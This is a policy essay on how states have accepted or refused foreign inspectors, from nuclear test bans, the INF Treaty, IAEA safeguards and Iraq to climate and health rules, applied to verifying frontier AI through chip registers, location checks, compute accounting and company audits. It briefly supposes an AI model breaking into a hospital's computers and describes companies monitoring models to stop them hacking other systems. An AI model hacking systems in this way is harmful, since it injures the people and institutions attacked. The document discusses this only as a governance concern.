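When a government will not admit inspectors, the other side can limit the agreement to what it can check from a distance. The nuclear powers did this in 1963. They had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that could have been either earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year, and the United States lowered its demand to seven. They could not agree on a number, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They continued testing underground.

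Eisenhower had meanwhile begun photographing the Soviet Union without its permission. American U-2 aircraft violated Soviet airspace from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August, the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite. The legal objection to satellites was much weaker because no state owns the space above its airspace. Soviet diplomats at first called spying from orbit illegal, but they dropped the complaint in 1963, when Soviet satellites were also photographing the United States.

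In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles turned this practice into a right. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify compliance by "national technical means", such as their own satellites and sensors, so neither had to admit inspectors. They promised not to interfere with each other's systems or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. They also set up a joint commission where each could raise anything that looked suspicious.

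National technical means include satellites that repeatedly photograph silos, shipyards and airfields so that analysts can see what has changed. They also include radars that track test missiles in flight and listening stations that pick up the radio signals the missiles send back to their engineers. Analysts use these signals to estimate the missiles' weight and range. These methods work well for large objects that take a long time to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation six years later.

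Satellites are poor at monitoring anything small, mobile or under a roof. The refusal to admit inspectors did not prevent arms control, but it largely decided which weapons the agreements covered. The 1972 interim agreement restricted launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count them, whereas spare missiles might sit in a warehouse. Satellites also could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. A second treaty, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, therefore treated every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads once either side had tested that type with them.

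### Letting inspectors in on agreed terms

The Soviet Union changed its position on inspection under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1986 it joined an agreement on military exercises in Europe that let other members inspect its territory at short notice up to three times a year, with no right of refusal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and let each side send inspectors to count the missiles, watch their destruction and later visit listed bases at short notice.

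American inspectors also lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk because it made a permitted missile whose first stage was much like a banned missile's. They could check departing vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The American government demanded this kind of access but was reluctant to grant it. Early in 1987 its negotiators asked for a right to inspect almost anywhere. When the Soviet government showed that it might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence contractors began to worry about having Soviet officers in their own buildings. In August the American government reduced its demand to a list of agreed sites.

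Nuclear safeguards had already allowed international inspectors into civilian plants for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must each conclude a safeguards agreement with it. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure, put seals on containers and install cameras. (Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar agency for AI.)

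West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take industrial secrets, and that countries with nuclear weapons would be spared inspection. Their objections improved the terms. The standard agreement limits routine inspections to agreed points in a plant and lets a state reject individual inspectors. The United States and Britain also offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, which the treaty did not require.

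Iraq exposed the weakness of these terms. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors who visited regularly before the 1991 Gulf War had found nothing seriously wrong. After the war they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and they had no routine right to enter.

In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two hours', and may take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Each state has to give its consent again to be bound by one,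 and some, including Brazil, have not done so.

Brazil has shown how a country can protect a secret without turning inspectors away. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying the design was commercially valuable. The IAEA objected that the screens kept it from doing its job. The two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay mostly covered but inspectors would see the pipes and valves around them, from which they could work out whether any uranium was going missing.

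Under managed access, inspectors begin with a specific question, and the host may hide whatever is not needed to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules. A host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It may also restrict a chemical analyser to reporting whether banned substances and their ingredients are present, so that the results do not reveal a company's other products. If the host closes off an area altogether, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

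British officials had developed some of these methods in the late 1980s by staging trial inspections of their own military sites. The trials gave them evidence about how much a visitor could learn, which had been mostly missing from the debate over inspection.

The convention uses managed access in its most ambitious procedure, the challenge inspection. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The 41-member executive council can stop an abusive request, but only if three quarters of members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and let them inside within 108. While they wait to enter, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

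From 1997 to 2025 no member requested a challenge inspection, even though several accused others of keeping or using chemical weapons. The accuser risks embarrassment if the team finds nothing, and may face a challenge in return. Four and a half days is also long enough to clean up a small laboratory. The United States weakened the procedure further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention does not allow such refusals. Routine inspections of declared plants have worked much better, and by 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

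States can also end access they have agreed to. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea where it suspected the government of hiding nuclear waste. North Korea called them military installations, refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which describes withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases, and six months later it suspended the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

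### Inspection by order

Iraq's government had no such choice after its defeat in 1991. Acting under Chapter VII, the Security Council passed a resolution that made the ceasefire conditional on the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, could inspect any site they named. Iraq called the resolution an assault on its sovereignty but accepted it three days after it passed.

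The inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and took apart the nuclear programme, but Iraqi officials obstructed them from the start. In September 1991 soldiers held a team of 44 in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found documents about the bomb programme and would not hand them back. The Iraqi government hid its biological weapons programme for four years. It admitted in 1995 that it had made such weapons, after inspectors had traced its purchases of the nutrients used to grow bacteria.

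To keep the inspections going, the Council maintained a near-total trade embargo that severely harmed ordinary Iraqis, and the United States and Britain repeatedly threatened or used force. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the pressure. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated an agreement in Baghdad that set special rules for eight presidential sites, where diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The agreement included a promise to respect Iraq's sovereignty. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years.

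Iraq had long accused UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. These reports gave later governments an example to cite when refusing inspectors.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new resolution, as an American-led force gathered nearby. They left in March 2003, before the invasion. The occupying powers found no weapons stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Because it had also obstructed inspectors for years, even its true denials had no credibility.

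The Security Council could override Iraq's objection because Iraq had lost a war and had no veto, and no permanent member was willing to use one on its behalf.

### Checking China's emissions

Countries have also disputed inspection outside arms control. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, China offered to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020. The United States wanted other countries to be able to check the results. President Obama said that without this accountability an agreement would be empty words on a page, and his secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, made American support for a fund of $100 billion a year conditional on transparency.

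China replied that it was paying for these cuts itself and would check them itself. Its negotiators accepted international verification of foreign-funded projects but said outside review of the rest would infringe its sovereignty. They also argued that the earlier climate treaties had put the main duties on rich countries, which had caused most of the warming up to then.

The leaders settled on softer wording, under which developing countries would measure their own actions and report every two years, followed by "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would ensure respect for national sovereignty. A few governments, including Venezuela's and Bolivia's, objected to the way a small group had written the accord, and the conference only took note of it. A year later in Cancún, the members adopted the same idea in a formal decision and added that the process would be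 non-intrusive and non-punitive.

The transparency system of the 2015 Paris Agreement covers all member countries and must be "respectful of national sovereignty". Countries have to report their emissions and their progress towards targets that they set themselves. Experts review the reports and can point out errors or gaps, but the rules forbid them to judge whether a country's target is adequate, and no one can demand entry to sites such as power stations.

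China thus got the wording it wanted but conceded part of its position by accepting a legal duty to report and undergo review, which earlier agreements had imposed mainly on rich countries. The limits matter less here than they would in arms control, because outsiders can check an official report against trade and energy statistics on coal, oil and gas, and against satellite estimates of some emissions. The United States, which had pressed hardest for checks on China, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the agreement.

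### Health rules without a right of entry

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects information about outbreaks under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. Governments strengthened the treaty in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. The WHO may now use reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources, and a government must answer its questions about them within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries, but it still has no right to send a team. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and the WHO could not carry out the study there without China's consent.

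The members amended the regulations again in June 2024. The changes define a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert, and require each country to name an authority to apply the rules. They do not give the WHO power to impose a lockdown. Each member had until July 2025 to opt out.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the amendments would interfere with the country's sovereign right to make its own health policy. They objected to vague terms and warned of pressure on Americans' speech, privacy and personal liberties. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus replied that the text respected sovereignty and that the WHO could not order lockdowns. The amendments took effect for most other members that September.

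The American statement was a weak reading of the text, because the regulations leave health laws to each country. But a rejection under the opt-out procedure is valid whatever its reasons, so Rubio and Kennedy could refuse consent even if their legal claims were wrong.

The negotiators of a separate Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, had tried to address this fear in the text. One clause denies the WHO any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's national laws or policies. It also lists the measures that opponents had warned about, including lockdowns, travel bans and compulsory vaccination. The WHO already lacked these powers, but the clause probably made it easier for some governments to vote for the agreement. It did not persuade the United States, which had already left the negotiations.

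Indonesia used a sovereignty objection to win concessions on the sharing of flu viruses. Around the start of 2007 it stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories, claiming sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. It complained that companies used the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other governments called withholding the samples reckless, since scientists needed them to track the disease. But in 2011 the WHO's members agreed that companies benefiting from the sharing system would contribute money and set aside vaccines or other supplies for use in a pandemic.

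### What governments got for letting inspectors in

Governments that accept intrusion usually get something in return, though few bargain as openly as Indonesia did. The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union access to American sites and removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. States that accept nuclear safeguards can import reactors and fuel more easily, and they get some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for ratification despite the inspections.

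The inspectors' question also has to be narrow. Counting missiles or weighing uranium requires much less access than finding out what a laboratory intends to do with its bacteria. When the question is narrow, a host can keep a great deal secret and still give a convincing answer. Mahley's strongest argument against the biological protocol was that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce useful information. Better technology or more access can change what inspectors are able to learn. On AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet.

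Secrecy is less valuable when outsiders already know much of what it protects. By 1972 Soviet silos had been visible from orbit for a decade, so the Soviet Union gave up little by promising not to hide them. This is one reason to build up outside monitoring even while a government refuses inspectors.

Even a rival state can meet several of these conditions. It can offer the same access it asks for, or open one of its own sites first. It can agree in advance on what inspectors may measure and let the host examine their instruments. Trial inspections at home, like the British ones, would show it which secrets were actually at risk. It would have more trouble proving that its inspectors were not spies, especially after UNSCOM, but the INF Treaty worked even though both sides assumed that some inspectors were spies.

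The hardest condition to meet is a rough balance between the two sides. In 1946 inspection would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had the only bombs. By 1987 both countries had far more warheads than they could use, and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in return for 846 American ones because doing so would no longer leave it defenceless against the United States. Better inspection rules cannot create that balance. Either the weaker side has to catch up, or the stronger side has to give up some of its lead before inspections have shown that this is safe. Baruch's plan ruled out the second option.

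## Could a state's objection block inspections of frontier AI?

The United States or China could keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres by refusing them entry, and no other government could lawfully force it to admit them. Most other countries are in a weaker position to refuse, because they import their AI chips and have no veto in the Security Council. Even if a state refuses inspections, outsiders can still learn some useful facts about a training run from satellites, chip sellers and the companies running it.

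How much a refusal protects a state also depends on what the inspectors want to know, because checking the size of a training run takes much less access than checking what the finished model can do.

### What inspectors would ask for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that a country's declared AI work matches its description, and that the country is not doing large amounts of undeclared AI work. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so a university laboratory would normally fall outside it. The table lists the main options and what each would require of the host state.

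| Method | What it reveals | What it needs from the host | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are and how fast they grow | Nothing | Site layout |
| Electricity data | Whether a site is running, and on what scale | Nothing if the figures are public, otherwise a utility's records | Business activity, expansion plans |
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips of which type | Reports from owners, though makers abroad can start the list | Purchases, total capacity |
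| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | No entry, but the chip must be online and answer | General location |
| Data centre visit | Number and type of chips, and how cables link them | Entry | Equipment, layout, security arrangements |
| Computing records | What the chips did and when | Access to records, and usually devices on site | Code, data and models, unless the method shields them |
| Interviews and protected reporting | Whether employees' accounts match the declaration | Access to staff and laws that protect them | Anything an employee knows |

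Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a picture of a roof shows little of the work under it. Electricity figures are more informative. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, and a site that uses that much power is clearly running its chips. It may be training a model or answering customers' questions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell which from power use alone if a state were determined to mislead them, though a brief look at the code might let them.

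Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Developers can spread one training run over several data centres, but the chips come from very few suppliers. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. He proposes registering every advanced chip under a unique number, then recording who holds it and conducting random audits. Manufacturers could start such a register without asking buyers' governments, but it would miss chips that China makes for itself unless China took part.

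A location check can then show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Scher and Thiergart see the method's imprecision as an advantage, because the check can confirm which country a chip is in without revealing the exact site.

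On-site inspections need no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed. They could also check how the chips are wired together, because training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions requires little traffic beyond a small group of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group can serve customers but cannot usefully join a large training run, and an inspector can confirm the arrangement without reading any code.

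Computing records are the most sensitive item. A data centre would keep a log of its chips' work, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work to check that the results match. The computer used for the rerun would need the real code, data and model, so the two governments would have to build a small data centre that both trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that could tap the traffic between chips, or measure the chips' power use, to test whether the log is complete.

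Interviews and whistleblower programmes need hardly any equipment and can cover every part of an agreement. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They may require a larger concession from the host state than a visit does. An engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about a secret government project could face prosecution for espionage, so the state would have to change its secrecy laws before anyone could safely speak.

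The methods that could start soonest are mostly the most intrusive ones. Scher and Thiergart expected the great majority of the approaches they surveyed to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues did not think the chip-based and sensor-based methods were yet reliable against a determined state. A government that objects to inspectors today could truthfully say that the tools that would protect its secrets are unfinished. That would be a better reason to fund the tools than to reject inspection permanently.

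### A training run in numbers

Suppose a treaty requires governments to report any training run of 10²⁶ computing operations or more. Belfield describes this as a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used it. Today's largest runs probably exceed it, but the method of checking is the same.

A company has 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

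If the company declares the run, the inspectors have to confirm how many chips it used, how fast they worked and for how long, and whether chips at other sites contributed. They do not need to see the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces and what a thief would most want to steal. They also do not need the training data, the names of customers or the purpose of the model.

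If the company says that it trained nothing so large, the inspectors have a harder task, because the site could have completed about twelve such runs in a year. They must establish that the computing time missing from the records is too little for even one. A run takes 29 days, or roughly 8 per cent of the site's annual capacity, so the company has to account for at least 92 per cent of its chips' time. A site with 5,000 of the same chips would need 19 months for the run, so inspectors could largely ignore it if they were sure that it was not working with others.

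A company may not want competitors to know how fast its chips run, because that reflects the quality of its engineering. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company in the example gets 40 per cent of that. To keep the actual speed secret, inspectors could assume the theoretical maximum. The run would then take only 11.6 days, and the company would have to open more of its records to account for the other almost 97 per cent of the year.

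Checking some of those records could require access to the weights. To rerun a sample of a training run, a computer has to load the model as it stood at that point, although no human inspector has to see it. To verify an agreement about what models can do, such as a ban on releasing any that can help design a biological weapon, testers would have to use the model and be sure that it was the one the company would release. Scher and Thiergart describe chips with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, so that testers could get their results without the company handing over its weights. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government.

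A treaty based on computing power is easier to check, but the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. Better data and algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing. Baker and colleagues accept that somebody has to work out separately whether such a rule reduces the risk. A government could reasonably refuse to admit inspectors on the grounds that computing power is the wrong thing to measure.

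### Signing a treaty, and leaving it

A state that has signed an inspection treaty can still refuse inspectors entry, leaving them with no direct evidence of what is inside. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that the other parties could presume the state is hiding something worse, as they do with nuclear safeguards. The presumption would sometimes be unfair, since a government might be protecting an unrelated military project. Managed access, which chemical weapons inspectors already use, would leave that government with fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

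The American government supports international verification in at least one field. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role, but did not explain how the system would work.

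This was a change from 2001, when an American negotiator told the convention's members that visits to laboratories would not catch cheats. But Trump proposed using AI to check biological work and did not offer to let anyone inspect AI itself, so his proposal is weak evidence that Washington would open its data centres. American officials would still find it awkward, after making that proposal, to describe international verification in itself as an affront to sovereignty.

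A government may be more willing to sign a treaty if it knows it can leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke considers a treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train a model. He expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and therefore to want a plausible way out. He argues that they become more likely to violate the treaty if it leaves them too little sovereignty. In his scenario, no country can switch off another's chips, and a country that cheats mainly risks its reputation. He thinks parties would quickly lose patience under these conditions.

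A government with a lawful exit plausibly has less reason to cheat, but Finke does not test this claim, and his survey of earlier treaties does not settle it. An easy exit also makes the treaty less valuable to everyone else, because a rival might stay only until it was ready to pull ahead.

Finke's proposed terms are meant to balance the two. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the cap. The governments themselves would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty bought the chips for a very large run and started building, the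 members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it.

This notice period does less to protect members from one another. A party that already had the 100,000 chips in the example could finish the run within a month of leaving. The others would at least have four months' warning, as long as inspections continued until the last day. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could realistically develop frontier AI.

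### Limits in domestic law

American law would limit a president who wanted to admit inspectors. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. The president can make some agreements without that vote, but officials would need an act of Congress to force a private company to let inspectors in.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm whose owner objected. The inspector could get a warrant without suspecting a violation, by showing a judge that the firm had been chosen under a neutral inspection plan. The court allows inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but AI is not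 currently one of them. Congress could write a similar warrant procedure for data centres, as it did for chemical plants in 1998, so the Fourth Amendment would probably delay inspections but not prevent them.

Trade secret protection is more likely to make a government owe compensation than to keep inspectors out. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide company's secret data as property. The government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential, but it owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing that disclosure was possible. A law that stated in advance what inspectors could see and whom they could tell would reduce what the government might owe, though this reasoning is less certain to cover a company that has no choice about the inspection. Companies would also worry about foreign inspectors, who often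 have immunity from prosecution, because a company might have nobody to sue if one of them leaked a secret.

Congress has begun to consider national versions of some of these measures. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

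China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and its counter-espionage law covers a broad range of documents related to national security. These rules would deter a Chinese company from inviting inspectors on its own. They would matter less if the Chinese government had signed the treaty, since it could give the approval itself.

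Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. Governments whose domestic law could block inspections therefore have to resolve the conflict before they sign, or negotiate an exception.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would not need the UN's approval, and each could make its consent depend on the other's. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two countries, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

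Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's State Council published nearly identical sentences, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The sentences do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

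The channel between the American and Chinese governments does not limit either's sovereignty much, because each decides what to tell the other. For the same reason, neither can use the channel to verify what it is told. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Chinese government would learn what the American government chose to pass on, and could not send anyone to inspect the developer's records.

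The planned US-China incident channel could still produce something useful to inspectors. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably hire technical staff to handle the reports. If they did all this, each country would have official records of its companies' failures, which do not now exist in any complete form. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was less hopeful and thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

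Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An outsider could hardly check this promise, since compliance depends on what happens inside military command posts. Sharing test methods is more relevant to inspection, because two governments that measure models in the same way can at least argue about the same results.

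### An order from the Security Council

The Security Council could order a country to admit AI inspectors, as it did with weapons inspectors in Iraq. But the United States and China would each veto an order against itself, and would probably veto one against a close partner if its own companies used data centres there.

The Security Council could be more useful once Washington and Beijing had agreed on rules for themselves and wanted other states to follow them. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A committee reviews governments' progress reports but has no inspectors. A resolution on the same model could oblige every state, including those that objected, to register large data centres and make their owners keep computing records.

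### Chips and markets as leverage

Countries that cannot make advanced chips have to buy them, and the seller can attach conditions. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. A government could still refuse the agency's inspectors as a matter of sovereignty, but its companies would have to use older chips.

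The US Congress is considering a much narrower condition in the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to know where their advanced chips are and to tell the government if they suspect that any have reached a prohibited user. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), a chipmaker could meet the requirement with inspections, sworn statements from customers or the kind of signal described above. An American company might therefore send inspectors into a data centre in Malaysia under a sales contract, with no treaty between the two governments, but they would learn only whether the chips were there.

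The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately, but not in writing, that it could comply. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A few days later, the last of the necessary committee leaders agreed to add the bill to the defence legislation that Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but the bill is not yet law.

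China objected early to the idea of tracking chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and positioning features in exported chips, and told Nvidia to explain the security risks and supply evidence, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported. The regulator was also concerned that the chips could be turned off from abroad. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors", Fortune (2025) reported.

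The complaint was easy to make under Chinese law, because a state may decide which products its companies can use. It also had some substance. The Chip Security Act would only reveal where chips are, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to confirm it before going online. Whoever issued the licences could presumably withhold them, which is close to what the Chinese regulator feared.

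Much of the difficulty depends on who runs the system. When an American company checks chip locations under an American law, Washington learns where other countries' chips are without those countries learning where America's are. Scher and Thiergart have in mind an agreement in which both sides locate each other's chips. China would have far less reason to call that surveillance, even though the technology could be almost the same.

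Leverage over China is also shrinking. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Threatening to withhold chips has little effect on a country that has already stopped relying on them. Tracking is more likely to work in places such as the Gulf and South-East Asia, where companies are building large data centres with American hardware.

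Other governments cannot use chip exports as leverage against the United States, but they can use access to their markets, because American companies want to sell their models abroad. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models on the European market and evaluate the models itself, wherever the developer trained them and without the American government's consent. A company can avoid these rules by keeping its models off the European market, and rules about sales barely apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and foreign governments may most want to know about those.

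### Auditors whom the companies invite

A company can let outsiders into its offices without a treaty. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may volunteer their most advanced models for government security tests for up to a month before release (Newsday (2026)). On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

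The one-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor then assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external auditors' reports. The White House announced on 3 December that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and that the board committees should meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

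The document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". It suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's administration had previously distrusted the groups best placed to do such audits, and that his former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing.

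An auditor with good access could see much of what an international inspector would ask for, including computing records and staff. But the company chooses the auditor, and under the accord the findings go to the company's board. Foreign governments have no right to read them. Those governments could ask the companies to publish a summary, or require one as a condition of selling models in their markets, and the companies might agree if the alternative were several different national audits.

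The American government could still stop an audit it disliked. It has already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and it could presumably restrict a foreign auditor's access too. A company's invitation to auditors therefore holds only as long as its government allows it. The American government would probably tolerate American auditors who reported to American boards much longer than a team that included Chinese experts. But the Chinese government has little reason to trust an audit it had no part in, and no Chinese company has signed the accord.

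## Does cross-border risk take frontier AI out of domestic jurisdiction?

Cross-border risk probably takes part of frontier AI out of domestic jurisdiction, because a government may have a duty to other countries to take reasonable care over what its companies build. But that duty would not give another state, or the UN, a right to send inspectors. People who argue for international oversight of AI often assume that the risk creates this right.

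Hardly anyone disputes that the risks cross borders. Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that "AI does not stop at borders" (Common Dreams, 2026). Chen Jing, a Chinese researcher quoted in China's state-run Global Times, thinks AI risks now exceed what any one country can govern (Zhang, 2026).

Cross-border risk is not enough to answer a sovereignty objection because, as Britain's delegate warned in 1952, practically everything a country does has effects abroad. Under the 1923 test, a matter stops being solely domestic when one state owes another a legal obligation about it. For frontier AI, the best candidate for such an obligation is the no-harm rule, the duty of reasonable care towards other states.

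### From a smelter to the climate

The rule began with a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphurous fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to injure another by fumes, at least when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct and set limits on the emissions.

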